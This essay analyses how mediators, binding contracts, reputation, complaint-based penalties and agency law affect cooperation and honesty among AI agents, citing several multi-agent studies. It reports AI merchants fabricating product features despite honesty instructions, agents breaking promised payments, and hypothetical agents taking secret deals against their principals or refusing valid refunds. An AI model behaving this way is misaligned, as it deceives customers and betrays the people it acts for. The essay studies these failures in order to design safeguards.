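A mediator is a third party that can move for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating earns 2, defecting earns 1 and cooperating without the mediator earns 0. If the other player hasn't, delegating earns as much as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice, even without future rounds.

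A contract for side payments can do the same. If anyone who defects has to pay the other player 1.50, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.50 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector now also earns 1.50, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game in which both players move at once, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which the researchers counted as two models. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.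 For mediation and contracts, the players each proposed a design and then voted on which to use.

The table shows the results on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | Average welfare | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
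| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, every arrangement except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation under the strict definition of equilibrium the researchers used, and the simpler form can under a weaker definition. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough δ. In practice, the two arrangements that don't depend on future interactions did best.

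The players could not break a contract they had accepted, because the program moved the points automatically. The score of 0.80 therefore measures how well models write, accept and respond to binding contracts, and is only weak evidence of whether they keep promises. The games also had no hidden effort, which Huang and colleagues found that selfish agents reduced under an enforced contract.

The models also did not gain equally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. It was hard to write contracts for the trust game, which most resembles the prepaid service. A contract makes cooperation stable there only if the second player loses at least 10 by keeping everything. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83 per cent of the time, and the other models' proposals did so between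 50 and 67 per cent of the time.

### Why δ seemed not to matter

In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 and found that this made little difference to cooperation between repeated partners.

This is weaker evidence of short-sightedness than it seems. For these payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile once δ reaches 0.5, and the stricter condition from laboratory games with people requires 0.67. All three tested values of δ are above both thresholds, so a model that applied the theory perfectly could cooperate equally often at each. A test at 0.3, below both thresholds, would have been more informative.

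When the models met a new partner each round, they cooperated more when δ, the chance of another round, was lower. This is harder to explain, because they then had less reason to protect their records. Game length may partly explain the result. The models cooperated more readily with partners who had no record than with partners who had just cooperated, and a lower δ gives more weight to the first round, when nobody has a record. On average, that round makes up 30 per cent of the game at δ = 0.7 but only 10 per cent at δ = 0.9.

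Showing models more history also reduced cooperation under the reputation mechanism. In theory, a longer chain of records should help, because it lets players distinguish someone who cheated from someone who was punishing a cheat. These models may have handled the extra information badly. An owner building a reputation system for agents can't assume that a longer record will work better.

Businesses tend to keep agents that make money, so the results under selection are encouraging. Selection removed the most cooperative model, GPT-4o, when there was no arrangement, but with mediation or contracts it removed models that failed to use them well. However, the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was, without training any of them. Training for profit could teach a model to exploit a badly written contract.

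### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* used CT-Bench, a game on a four-by-four board, to test whether agents can write useful contracts. Two players cross the board to a goal, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, so a player who uses a chip on a partner's move gives up 5 points now in return for help later.

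Without a contract, these promises weren't binding. Six older models, each playing against a copy of itself, failed to make 32 per cent of the payments they had promised. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 1 per cent and a small Qwen model on 94 per cent. Some players had run out of the right chips, so these figures include payments they couldn't make.

The researchers then let the players negotiate before the game. In one version, another model turned the agreement into a list of the squares each player would pay for, and a program enforced the payments. A player who couldn't make a payment scored zero. These contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

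In a second version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judging model read the conversation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, this version did worse than no contract.

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 79% |
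| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the others, roughly 1.3 for each player. Each player needed help with two, so both types left some squares to be covered by further trades. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many of these trades as the other players, and when they refused one, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time. They seem to have assumed that the contract already covered everything they needed.

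On boards where only one player needed help, contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and left the stronger player no better off. A third type of contract let players trade points for reaching the goal, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one player received any. Binding contracts can make agents keep their promises, but they don't ensure that the promises were fair or that both sides had a reason to sign.

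### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace often can't tell whether a seller's claims are true, and sees only the complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) simulated a market in which 30 AI merchants wrote listings for real products. The merchants ran on four older models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they were under pressure to compete, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added to their listings were false, although their instructions told them to be honest. Rewording those instructions didn't reliably help.

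The researchers designed a penalty called CARP, which lowers a seller's rating by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current rating between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ, about 7.5 per cent, allows for the mistaken complaints that even an honest seller receives. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same excess complaints.

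Suppose c is 1 and 12.5 per cent of buyers complain, 5 points above the threshold. A seller with a perfect rating loses 0.23, or just over one star out of five. Buyers tend to check a trusted seller less, so fewer of its lies lead to complaints, and the harsher penalty makes up for this. It also partly solves the earlier problem of reputations too good for one failure to damage.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91 per cent under a constant penalty and 96 per cent under three standard reputation rules, because those rules punished them for mistaken complaints. But a careful liar can stay just below the threshold. The calculated harm from such a seller is 0.023 on a scale where 1 means that every buyer was misled, and it rises to 0.125 if false complaints become four times as common. The penalty stops working once real complaints are no more common than false ones.

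### Why losing sales was not enough

The merchants hardly changed their listings when CARP reduced their ratings and sales. They became more honest only when the researchers added SPARC, a short note shown after a rating fell. The note didn't mention honesty, but reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything it had done that might have reduced them.

| What changed | Effect on the share of false claims |
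|---|---|
| Adding a general note, with no penalty | Between 4 points higher and 2 points lower |
| Adding the penalty to the general note | Almost none |
| Replacing the general note with a lasting SPARC note, and adding the penalty | 57 to 62 points lower for Gemma and Llama, 17 to 34 points lower for the other two |

A language model doesn't adjust its weights when it loses a sale. It sees the lower rating as a number in its input, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may never connect that number with its own false claims. Adding a note to the prompt that explained how false claims affect ratings and then sales led models to talk about correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false. If the note disappeared once the rating recovered, the models that fabricated most went back to making false claims, so the researchers made the note permanent after the rating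 first fell.

Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty. The comparison only partly supports this, because every merchant that received the SPARC note had also lost reputation. The note's suggestion to reconsider recent behaviour may itself imply that the merchant has done something wrong. Newer models may also make the connection without help. In ContractSim, a sentence about losing future contracts was enough to prevent most breaches.

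The marketplace can impose CARP, but it may be unable to add a note to a seller's prompt. The penalty still protects some buyers without the note, because a seller with a poor rating reaches fewer of them. An institution can therefore limit the damage an agent does even if the agent never learns from its losses.

### A good contract can spoil a better relationship

Formal checks leave something out, and agents may neglect it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies how firms combine pay based on measured performance with discretionary bonuses. One of its cases is Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-report company that paid its salespeople commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that salespeople had overstated customers' past use to sell them more.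 Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs.

Adding a formal contract can also weaken an informal one. Suppose the agent and the buyer in the prepaid service each earn 4 a month from an unwritten promise of good work, and δ is 0.8. Cheating would cost the agent future profits worth 16 today, so it keeps its promise. Now suppose an inspector can certify a basic version of the service. If the promise fails, the two can fall back on a formal contract for that version, which earns each of them 3.50 a month. Cheating now costs the agent only 0.50 a month, worth 2 today, so it skimps.

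Splitting the payment differently can't make the promise credible. If trust broke down, the two sides together would lose 1 a month, which is worth 4 today, less than the 6 that good work costs. They therefore use the formal contract and earn a combined 7 a month instead of 8. The inspector has made them both worse off by reducing what they would lose if trust broke down.

The opposite can happen if the formal contract can't support any trade without trust. Suppose a delivery tracker is such a contract, but it saves the agent 1 a month while the relationship lasts. The agent then earns 5 a month from honest work, and the smallest δ that keeps the agent honest falls from 0.60 to about 0.55.

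Baker and colleagues found both effects in one model. A firm pays a worker one bonus for measured output and another, at its discretion, for contributions that no court could verify. In their numerical example, no discretionary bonus is credible if the measure is very accurate, because the firm could break its promise and do almost as well with measured pay. As the measure gets worse, the discretionary bonus can grow. Once the measure is so poor that a contract based on it alone would lose money, improving it also helps the firm keep its promise to pay the discretionary bonus.

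This is a reason to be cautious about adding escrow to a relationship that already works, such as the rose exporter's with the florist. A completely short-sighted agent (δ = 0) has no such relationship to damage, so its owner can add formal checks without this risk.

### Whom can a cheated customer hold responsible?

A customer can often sue the company behind an AI agent, although *The Agent Economy* argues that ordinary contract enforcement fails for AI agents because nobody can sue the agents themselves. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has long dealt with this relationship between customer, company and agent.

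*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the main American rules for human agents. If an agent has authority to make a deal and says whom they represent, the contract is between the principal and the third party. The principal may also have to honour an unauthorised deal if the principal gave the third party good reason to think the agent had authority. A job title and a company email address can be enough. By the same reasoning, a company that presents a chatbot as its customer service desk would find it hard to disown the chatbot's promise of a refund.

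Other protections depend on the agent's ability to pay. When a human agent conceals that they are acting for someone else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. An agent who exceeds their authority can also be liable for the third party's losses. Software has no money of its own, so the third party recovers nothing under these rules unless the law holds a person or company liable in its place.

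Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent. They give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has kept a table empty and doesn't know whom to pursue. A deposit would protect it without a lawsuit. Banks can often reverse a card charge if the seller doesn't deliver, much like a cancellation period. Reversals protect a customer who has paid but not a supplier who has delivered and is still waiting for the money.

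Under agency law, an agent owes a duty of loyalty to its principal and doesn't have to care equally about the other side, so an agent that drives a hard bargain with a supplier is doing its job. The duty does forbid secret deals against the principal. For example, a shopping agent would breach it by choosing a $450 record player over an identical one at $425 because the company that runs the agent had an arrangement with the more expensive seller.

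Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that when an agent causes harm outside a contract, the principal is liable if it authorised or later approved the wrongful act, or if its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent caused the harm. American agency law recognises only people and organisations as agents, so Kolt uses these rules as a guide, without claiming that they already apply to software.

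Financial penalties on the software would achieve little unless someone designed it to pursue money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that designing it that way would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Penalties on the owner can work, but only if the owner then changes the agent's goal or restricts its actions. Few people would go to court over a service that cost 10, so the law is likely to deter large frauds better than small, repeated neglect.

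Oliver also warns that under traditional rules, a principal's liability depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. When an agent refuses a valid refund, the liable party might be the deployer who told it to maximise this month's balance, or the developer who knew from testing that the model tended to ignore refund requests.
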